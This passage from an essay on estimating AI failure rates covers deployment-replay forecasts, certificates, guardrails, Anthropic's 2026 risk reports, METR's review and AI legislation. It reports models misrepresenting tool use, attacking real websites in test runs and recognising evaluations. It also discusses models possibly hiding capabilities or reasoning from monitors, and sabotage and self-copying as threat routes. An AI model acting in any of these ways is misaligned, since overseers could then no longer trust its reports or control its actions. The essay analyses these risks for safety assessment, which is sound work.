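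Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the risk from the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so versions of most questions were in both groups. Real users will ask questions the developer didn't think of, and attackers will adapt to whatever the model refuses. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes either.

### Models that recognise tests

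A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognise tests by asking a separate copy of the model whether transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 99–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from ordinary use. The tests were often recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

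In 27% of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act on that knowledge.

More testing may not correct an underestimated failure rate if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 queries, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 30,000 tests, only about 300 would show its normal behaviour, so there is a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The tester would then report an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, when the true rate in use is ten times higher.

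### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid both unrepresentative queries and recognisable tests by replaying real conversations. They take recent conversations from users who allow it, remove the old model's last reply, and have the new model write another. A third model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, they grade the new model's real conversations the same way and compare the rates. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones.

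OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. The median error across the models was 1.5-fold.

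The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2. At a million replies a day, that is 352 cases a day instead of 17. Differences between the replay software and the real product caused most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may reduce such errors.

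Replaying conversations was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But its predictions of the rates were not clearly more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, replaying had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it had the smaller error for 8 of 11.

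The comparison also can't detect misbehaviour that the graders miss, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. Formal certificates have a related weakness. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that relying on learned evaluators can break the statistical assumptions behind a certificate, so a system can appear certified while violating its safety constraints.

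OpenAI states that replaying conversations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate would happen almost 5,000 times a day. The method gives fairly accurate rates for common misbehaviour, but rare catastrophes still require extrapolation or a deliberate search. Jones and colleagues checked their extrapolations only against generated queries, so the evidence is weakest for the most serious failures.

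### Certificates and changed conditions

Even an accurate forecast describes only the conditions in which the developer collected the data. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, explains why statistical care can't remove this limit. The paper considers systems that check events against a rule, such as one requiring hospital staff to respond to a low-oxygen alert within a set time. An AI system may propose a revised rule, but a separate program decides whether to adopt it. The program collects new outcomes after choosing the proposal and adopts the revision only if a lower bound on its success rate is high enough. The bound is anytime-valid, so checking it repeatedly doesn't weaken it.

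The certificate covers the average chance of success over the outcomes that the program used, which do not include the first alert after adoption. Suppose two hospitals have identical records up to the day they adopt the rule, and the next day one loses half its night staff. Both have the same certificate, but their success rates now differ, and no analysis of the earlier records could have told them apart. A claim about the future therefore also requires assuming that conditions will stay sufficiently similar.

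This assumption is doubtful for language models because releasing a model changes the conditions. Users discover and share jailbreaks, and developers add tools. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates within a single deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next. Some of the variation within a deployment may reflect OpenAI's updates to the system prompt, which can also invalidate a certificate.

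A certificate for a language model should therefore have an expiry date and list the conditions that must not change. The developer can renew it using recent conversations. Lanotte's argument still applies to the renewed certificate, but frequent renewal leaves less time for conditions to change.

Lanotte also shows how an average can hide a failure in the cases that matter most. If 1% of alerts are emergencies and staff miss all of them, the overall success rate can still be 99%. The paper therefore requires a separate certificate for those cases. In its example, certifying a 90% success rate for emergencies at an error probability of 1.25% takes 928 successes without a failure. With emergencies at 1% of alerts, the hospital must wait for about 92,800 alerts. A test with a fixed sample size would need only 42 emergencies, but it would require independent outcomes and allow only one look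 at the results. A developer who wants a certificate for a rare but dangerous kind of query faces the same delay, unless they can collect such queries separately.

### Blocking single actions

Another approach is to check each action just before the system takes it. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, by Yoshua Bengio, describes a guardrail that he and colleagues proposed in 2024. It estimates an upper bound on the probability that an action will cause harm in its context, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. Because the guardrail checks every action, the developer doesn't need to predict which queries will arrive or assume that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

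The bound has to allow for uncertainty about how the world works. The guardrail weights many hypotheses by how well they explain past data, then searches for a plausible one that predicts a high probability of harm. The bound is valid if the true hypothesis predicts no higher probability of harm than this cautious one.

Suppose an AI agent wants to delete some old files. There is a 99% chance that nobody needs them, in which case the chance of harm is 1 in 10 million. There is a 1% chance that another program depends on them, in which case the chance of harm is 1 in 100. The average chance of harm is about 1 in 10,000, and the cautious bound, which assumes the worse case, is 1 in 100. A guardrail with a limit of 1 in a million would block the deletion whichever figure it used.

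Now suppose further checks reduce the chance of a dependent program to one in a million. The average falls to about 1 in 9 million, well within the limit. The cautious bound stays at 1 in 100 unless the guardrail ignores that hypothesis as too implausible. Someone has to choose how implausible a hypothesis must be before the guardrail ignores it. Ignoring too many hypotheses makes the bound unsafe, while ignoring too few blocks most useful actions. Bengio lists excessive caution among the open problems.

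A limit that sounds strict for one action can permit a great deal of harm in total. Angell and colleagues point out that a one in a million chance of a harmful output on each of a million daily queries means one harmful output a day on average. Over a billion actions, the same limit allows

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 expected harms

This figure doesn't depend on whether the harms are independent. If the harms are independent and every action's risk is at the limit, at least one harm is practically certain. To keep the chance of any harm over a billion actions within 1%, the union bound requires an average limit of 1 in 100 billion per action.

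Most actions would probably be far below the limit. If only one in 1,000 were at the limit and the rest were harmless, a billion actions would cause one harm on average. An operator could therefore set a total risk budget instead of relying only on a limit for each action. The guardrail would add up the bounds of the actions it allows and stop, or prompt a person to decide, when the budget ran out. Routine actions would use little of the budget, leaving more for the few that are both risky and valuable.

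The right limit also depends on what counts as harm. Under the loss rule for drug approval, a limit of one in a million makes sense when the harm is about a million times as bad as losing the benefit of the action. That limit is too strict for an action that could at worst produce a rude email, and may be far too lenient for one that could cause a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds only in toy settings, where a computer can calculate the probabilities exactly. A practical guardrail would need a neural network to estimate them, and the network would make mistakes. Bengio also asks how to prevent an agent from learning to find loopholes in the estimator. An agent that keeps proposing variations of a blocked action could eventually get one approved by mistake, just as a supplier could by resubmitting a bad lot. The guardrail would therefore have to count rejected attempts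 as well as approved actions, and call in a person after a few rejections.

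## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

A guardrail can limit the risk of each action, but a developer still has to decide whether to use or release a model at all. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its decisions in risk reports that cover all its models together. In the 186-page August 2026 report, Anthropic is unusually frank about its mistakes, but it gives most of its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low", so it is hard to tell how much risk it has decided to accept.

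### Ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk of catastrophe from four threats. Two involve chemical or biological weapons, one involves automated research that speeds up technology dangerously, and one involves sabotage by the models themselves. Anthropic now calls the last of these "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, gave it its first rating, and the company has since revised the wording several times:

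| Published | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Low |

In April Anthropic thought that the risk had risen but was still "very low". In June the company's document on Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text, until Anthropic corrected the summary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that neither term seems to have a strict definition. A reader who noticed the mismatch in June therefore couldn't have worked out how much it mattered.

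Model 2 is slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic uses it heavily for its own work but has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping the model inside the company prevents misuse by customers but does much less to prevent sabotage, because a model that helps build and test its successors has its best opportunities for sabotage inside the company.

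### How the August report divides the risk

By Anthropic's definition, a model is misaligned when something in its processing could affect its output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. Honest mistakes don't count. The August report divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, after safeguards, into three parts:

total risk = covered risk + risk by other routes + risk from deliberate tampering

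Anthropic lists eight routes to the covered risk. For example, a model might undermine safety research, corrupt the data used to train later models, or copy itself to outside computers. Deliberate tampering means that a person or another AI system intentionally made the model misaligned.

Anthropic then divides covered risk by the kind of misalignment. Some kinds are already known. An unknown kind may be pervasive, appearing in so many situations that testing should reveal it, or it may depend on a context that tests could easily miss. For each kind,

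risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

The ratings for these factors are as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm combined | (see left) | Low |

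Mowshowitz calls these equations accounting identities, which are true by definition. They help only if someone can estimate the factors, though they do at least show where an estimate is missing. The probability that unknown pervasive misalignment would lead to catastrophe, for example, is unrated. If "very low" means 1 in 1,000 and "somewhat low" means 1 in 3, the risk from such misalignment is 1 in 3,000 when that probability is 100% and 1 in 300,000 when it is 1%.

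Some of the ratings also combine several judgements. Anthropic's argument that safeguards would prevent most of the harm has four steps. A model that tried to do damage would probably try several times. Many of those attempts would probably happen where the company monitors its models. The monitoring would probably detect at least one, and staff would then probably stop the harm. People use "probably" for chances as different as 70% and 99%. If each step has a 99% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the argument fails 4% of the time. At 90% it fails 34% of the time, and at 70% it fails 76%.

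### Why the rating rose

Anthropic concluded that its claims about covered risk supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased, and it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of old records, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

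Anthropic judges that the models' actions were misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model still attacked.

Raising the overall rating is a reasonable way to allow for mistakes that the formula leaves out, and Anthropic has found others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one gap in the safeguards lasted eleven months. The August report's section on weapons also retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low".

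But the hacking incidents are evidence about one factor, the chance that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the company notices 95% of serious incidents and a 10% chance that it notices only half. A single missed incident should raise the probability of the worse case from 10% to 53%. An assessor who only adds a general margin at the end may leave the estimate of that factor far too favourable, and the same estimate will go into the next report.

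Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic could never have justified rating the total risk "very low", because it rates the risk from deliberate tampering as "low" and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. The objection is correct if the words mean the same thing throughout. The claims supported "very low" only for covered risk, and the other two parts should have brought the total to "low" even without any hacking incidents.

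### The claim that supports the others

In the August report, Anthropic first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. For example, it argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely because nobody has seen it in earlier models, which is good evidence only if those models couldn't have hidden it.

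The claims therefore can't count as separate safeguards, any more than two pumps can when one power failure stops both. A better calculation treats the two cases separately. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the first claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false, and that there is a 5% chance that it is false. Then

total risk = 0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 2,000

About 98% of this total comes from the case in which the claim is false. Better safeguards that cut the risk in the favourable case tenfold would therefore hardly change the total. Reducing the chance that the claim is false from 5% to 1% would lower the total to about 1 in 9,000. Most of the effort should go into testing the first claim and limiting the damage if it is wrong.

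The evidence for the claim is that models do badly in tests of covert behaviour. They are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving incriminating plans out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. These results are less reassuring than they would be for most other abilities, because a model that was good at hiding things might deliberately do badly, especially if it recognised the tests.

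Suppose a model without covert capabilities would produce reassuring results 99% of the time, and a model with them would do so half the time. An assessor who initially put the chance that the claim was false at 5% should lower it only to 2.6% after a reassuring result. The total risk would then be about 1 in 3,700. Repeating the tests would help less each time, since a model that fooled the first test would probably fool the next.

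Errors in training have also weakened the evidence. Developers often grade a model's answers during training and reward it accordingly. If the grader also sees the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to leave out thoughts that would lower its grade. Anthropic estimates that graders saw the reasoning in 5.1% of the training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, though it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

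Anthropic's other main protection is monitoring, in which AI models review records of internal use and pass the most worrying cases to people. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz was reassured at first, but changed his mind because this meant the known weaknesses were worse.

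None of this makes a catastrophe likely. A commenter on a post by Redwood Research, a safety research group, quotes it as arguing that alignment tests aren't yet critical, because models as capable as Mythos seem unlikely, even before testing, to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz also thinks models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now. But if confidence in safety comes mainly from a judgement, made before testing, that today's models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it should fall with each more capable model, even if the test results stay the same.

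### METR's review of the February report

METR checked the February report's section on automated research in detail. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", mainly because it believed Opus 4.6 could not replace its entry-level researchers. The main evidence for this was a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests.

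METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support the rating. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have given that answer even if they thought the chance was 40%.

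Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but warned that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

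The February report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR treated this as a significant error because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Even with a perfect survey, ruling out full automation would not rule out the danger, because models could greatly speed up AI research without replacing anyone completely. For instance, they could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

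METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have this evidence from public use when it released the model, and will never have it for a model like Model 2, which only Anthropic uses. An internal model therefore needs stronger evidence from tests.

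During the review, Anthropic gave METR extra information, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes. METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, such as a clear statement about the missing answer. It dropped two criticisms from this version but still found the evidence inadequate.

By August, Anthropic had a more concrete measure. It gave models real problems that its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solved reliably, and counted how often each model found the cause. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. These figures let anyone see how close a model is to the limit and question whether 85% is the right one. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating for automated research to "low" and said it was less confident than before.

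### Who decides, and compared with what

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. It describes dangerous capabilities and calls for a "strong argument" that each is under control, so the same two people judge both how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable.

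Outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review and has a say in who the reviewers are, powers Anthropic gave it in April. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested a review of the August report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information. These terms are better than those of METR's review, which Anthropic had the right to veto but didn't.

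The policy also distinguishes absolute from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk is high but wants to go ahead partly because the marginal risk is low, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

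Anthropic considers marginal risk because a careful developer who stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. That could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and there is a 1% chance that a criminal will use one of them to cause a catastrophe. If any one company withdrew its model, the criminal would use another. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although together they create the 1% risk.

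It therefore makes sense to require more people to approve a decision that depends on marginal risk. But the requirement applies only once Anthropic has judged the absolute risk to be high. In February it rated every threat "low" or "very low" and concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. So the rating helps determine who makes the decision, but the policy doesn't attach a number to "low" or "high".

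### How readers interpret probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, does define its probability terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people to read sentences from the panel's reports and say what probabilities the sentences conveyed.

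The readers gave numbers much closer to 50% than the panel intended, and being able to look up the definitions did not fix this. Their answers also depended on what they already believed about climate change. Budescu and colleagues later found the same tendency towards 50% in a study of 24 countries and 17 languages. People typically took "very likely" to mean closer to 70% than to 90%. Printing the numerical range beside each term helped, though many readers still gave figures outside it.

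These readers were members of the public, but experts can also disagree about what a verbal estimate of probability means. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that Soviet allies would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) he recalls asking the colleagues who had agreed on this wording what they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

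The same thing may be happening with Anthropic's ratings. Mowshowitz agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, but he is inclined to call the risk "medium". He and Anthropic may disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, or they may mean the same probability and use different words for it.

The Space Shuttle is the best-known case of such a disagreement inside one organisation. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected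 to lose only one.

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

Feynman later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would prevent a flight from being completed. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it and was relying on experience and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000, an extremely confident estimate that his modest-sounding refusal to give a number had concealed.

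### Numbers without false precision

The simplest improvement would be to print a range of probabilities beside each rating. The IPCC's scale is too coarse for this because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a one in a million chance call for different decisions, so each range would have to be about ten times lower than the one before it.

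A risk report should also state what event its estimate covers and over what period, and give the chance that each major assumption is false. With the invented numbers above, it could put the chance that a covered model causes a catastrophe in the next six months at about 1 in 2,000, and explain that nearly all of this risk comes from a 5% chance that models can act covertly. If the assessors disagree, the report should give each estimate separately. The most important fact about the shuttle estimates was that the people closest to the engines were the most worried, and an average would have hidden it.

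The main objection, which applies to any risk model for AI, is that guesses would look like measurements. The shuttle managers gave a figure of 1 in 100,000, and it was badly wrong. METR doubts that Anthropic's employees can accurately judge even how AI affects their own work. Readers might also remember "1 in 2,000" and forget where it came from.

These are good reasons to give wide ranges and explain how the assessors arrived at them, but weaker reasons to use only words, which are harder to check than an explicit guess. Because the managers had given a figure, for example, Feynman could show that it was absurd.

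Anthropic already gives numbers for one threat, the development of new biological or chemical weapons. The August report puts the chance that a given group will attempt this at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt will succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone will then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. For ten such groups, these ranges multiply to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, matching the range Anthropic cites. The range is very wide, but the separate estimates let Mowshowitz say which figures he finds too low, such as the chance of accidental use.

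A "low" risk can still mean large expected damage. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The top of its range for new weapons is about 0.2% a year, and it thinks such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At that probability, the expected damage would be at least twice as large as in the COVID-19 example.

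A decision also doesn't always need a precise number. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefits of a model. The loss rule then allows a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000. If the risk is 1 in 100 when models can act covertly and 1 in 100,000 when they can't, the overall risk reaches that limit when the chance that they can act covertly is about 10%. Decision-makers need to agree only on whether this chance is below 10%, not on whether it is 2% or 5%.

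## Laws and proposals that set an acceptable failure rate for AI

Anthropic decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and no law gives it a figure to meet. Aviation authorities publish a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators publish limits on core damage. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) observe that no major set of rules for AI states an acceptable level of risk in numbers or provides a way to test a system against it. They propose a method for doing both.

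### What the EU, California and Britain require

The EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must manage risks so that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act therefore requires something like a failure-rate limit, but the provider chooses it.

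Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. A hospital comparing two diagnostic systems could therefore see that one is wrong in 1 case in 100 and the other in 1 in 1,000. The article does not specify whether an error rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the EU was negotiating the law, called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It argued for weighing costs against benefits and for more guidance from regulators. The final text still requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, without mentioning cost. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* suggests reading the Act through an established principle of safety law, that risks should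 be "as low as reasonably practicable". A safeguard that cost €100 million and prevented €1,000 of expected harm would be technically feasible but not reasonably practicable. This reading makes the law easier to follow, but the provider still has to estimate the probability of harm.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers who follow it define their own risk tiers and criteria for accepting a risk. Committing to these in advance makes a bad result harder to excuse later, but developers can choose lenient criteria.

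California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but sets no limit on its probability. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not specify what probability was unreasonable.

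Britain has no law specifically about the safety of the most capable models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Even if the government set a limit, several of the other gaps would make it hard to enforce. Britain's AI Security Institute can test new models before release only if developers cooperate, and the government lacks powers to halt a deployment.

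### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same figures.

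Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the severity threshold came directly from California law. But that law uses it to define which risks developers must write about, while the draft uses it to set when the government may act.

The reported test covers how bad the harm must be and how soon it might happen, but gives no probability. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of helping someone kill 60 people next month, and another has a 1% chance of causing a million deaths in the next ten years. The expected number of deaths is 54 for the first and 10,000 for the second. The first would clearly qualify for blocking, but the second might not because its harm isn't imminent, even though the loss rule from drug approval gives a much stronger reason to stop it.

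The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

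In the loss rule, approval depends on both B, the benefit lost by refusing a good system, and L, the loss from accepting a bad one. Under the draft, the court would weigh B in full but consider L only to decide whether it reaches the minimum. A risk of 51 deaths and a risk of 51 million deaths would both reach it.

The draft would also prevent the Commerce Department from setting standards for what counts as a safe model, so the department couldn't add a failure-rate limit later. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, which would raise the false-pass rate without anyone measuring it. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that sets requirements for evaluators.

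Cimino defends the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and that courts already act quickly on urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that those hazards are ordinary, while some mistakes with AI would be permanent. He wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

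Mowshowitz has the better argument about short delays, because they make B small. Suppose that blocking a model for ten days costs $100 million and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Blocking the model is then worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe in those ten days is above 1 in 10,000, which is far below the probability at which most people would call a catastrophe imminent. A permanent ban costs much more and justifies a stricter standard of proof. Cimino has since conceded that it is probably time to re-evaluate the severity thresholds, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

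### A public limit, then a test

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose certifying systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets and publishes the operating domain and the failure-rate limit, δ. The developer then tests the system on samples from that domain and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than δ. They compare δ to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some people will still die in crashes at speeds below it.

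Since the authority sets the limit beforehand, a developer can't relax it after a disappointing result. An outside tester can repeat the test without seeing the system's internal workings, and the result will either support the certificate or invalidate it. By contrast, a file showing that a company followed its risk-management process contains no estimate of how often the system fails. A major update or a change in where people use the system would require a new test.

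In their proposal, the operating domain consists of small variations around ordinary inputs, such as changes in lighting or phrasing. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the failures these variations cause. Perl and others had earlier found that leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time after trivial changes in wording or format.

### How RoMA estimates a failure rate

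For the second stage, Levy and Perl recommend RoMA (short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a tool that Levy had developed with Guy Katz. It starts with one input that a neural network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and proceeds as follows:

1. Make many copies of the photograph, each with small random changes.
2. Run the network on each copy. The network gives every possible label a confidence score, and RoMA records the highest score among the wrong labels.
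3. Check whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again.
4. Use the curve's mean and standard deviation to calculate how often a wrong label would score above a chosen threshold.

(The paper uses δ for this threshold too, although it is a confidence score and not a failure rate.)

Suppose that the highest wrong score averages 0.20 over 1,000 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is then

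(0.50 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 6

standard deviations above the mean. A normally distributed score is that high about once in a billion times. RoMA would therefore report a failure rate of one in a billion after 1,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 for the same tests.

The difference comes entirely from assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.36 in this example, so the tests provide no evidence about how often scores reach 0.50. If one change in 100,000 puts glare directly over the pedestrian and always fools the network, the 1,000 copies will almost certainly not include it. RoMA would then report one in a billion, although the true rate would be at least 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such a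 narrow flaw could lead the tool to certify an unsafe system.

Confidence scores can't be exactly normally distributed, because they stay between 0 and 1 while a normal curve extends forever in both directions. This mismatch hardly affects estimates of common failures, which depend on the middle of the curve, but it matters for a one-in-a-billion estimate, which depends on the tail.

A companion tool, gRoMA, extends the estimate to a whole category, such as all photographs of pedestrians. It draws photographs at random, runs RoMA on each and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true one. The bound accounts for chance in the choice of photographs, but not for errors in the curve fitted to each one.

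gRoMA also uses only photographs that the network classified correctly before any changes. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in unaltered photographs, those misses don't count towards the certified failure rate.

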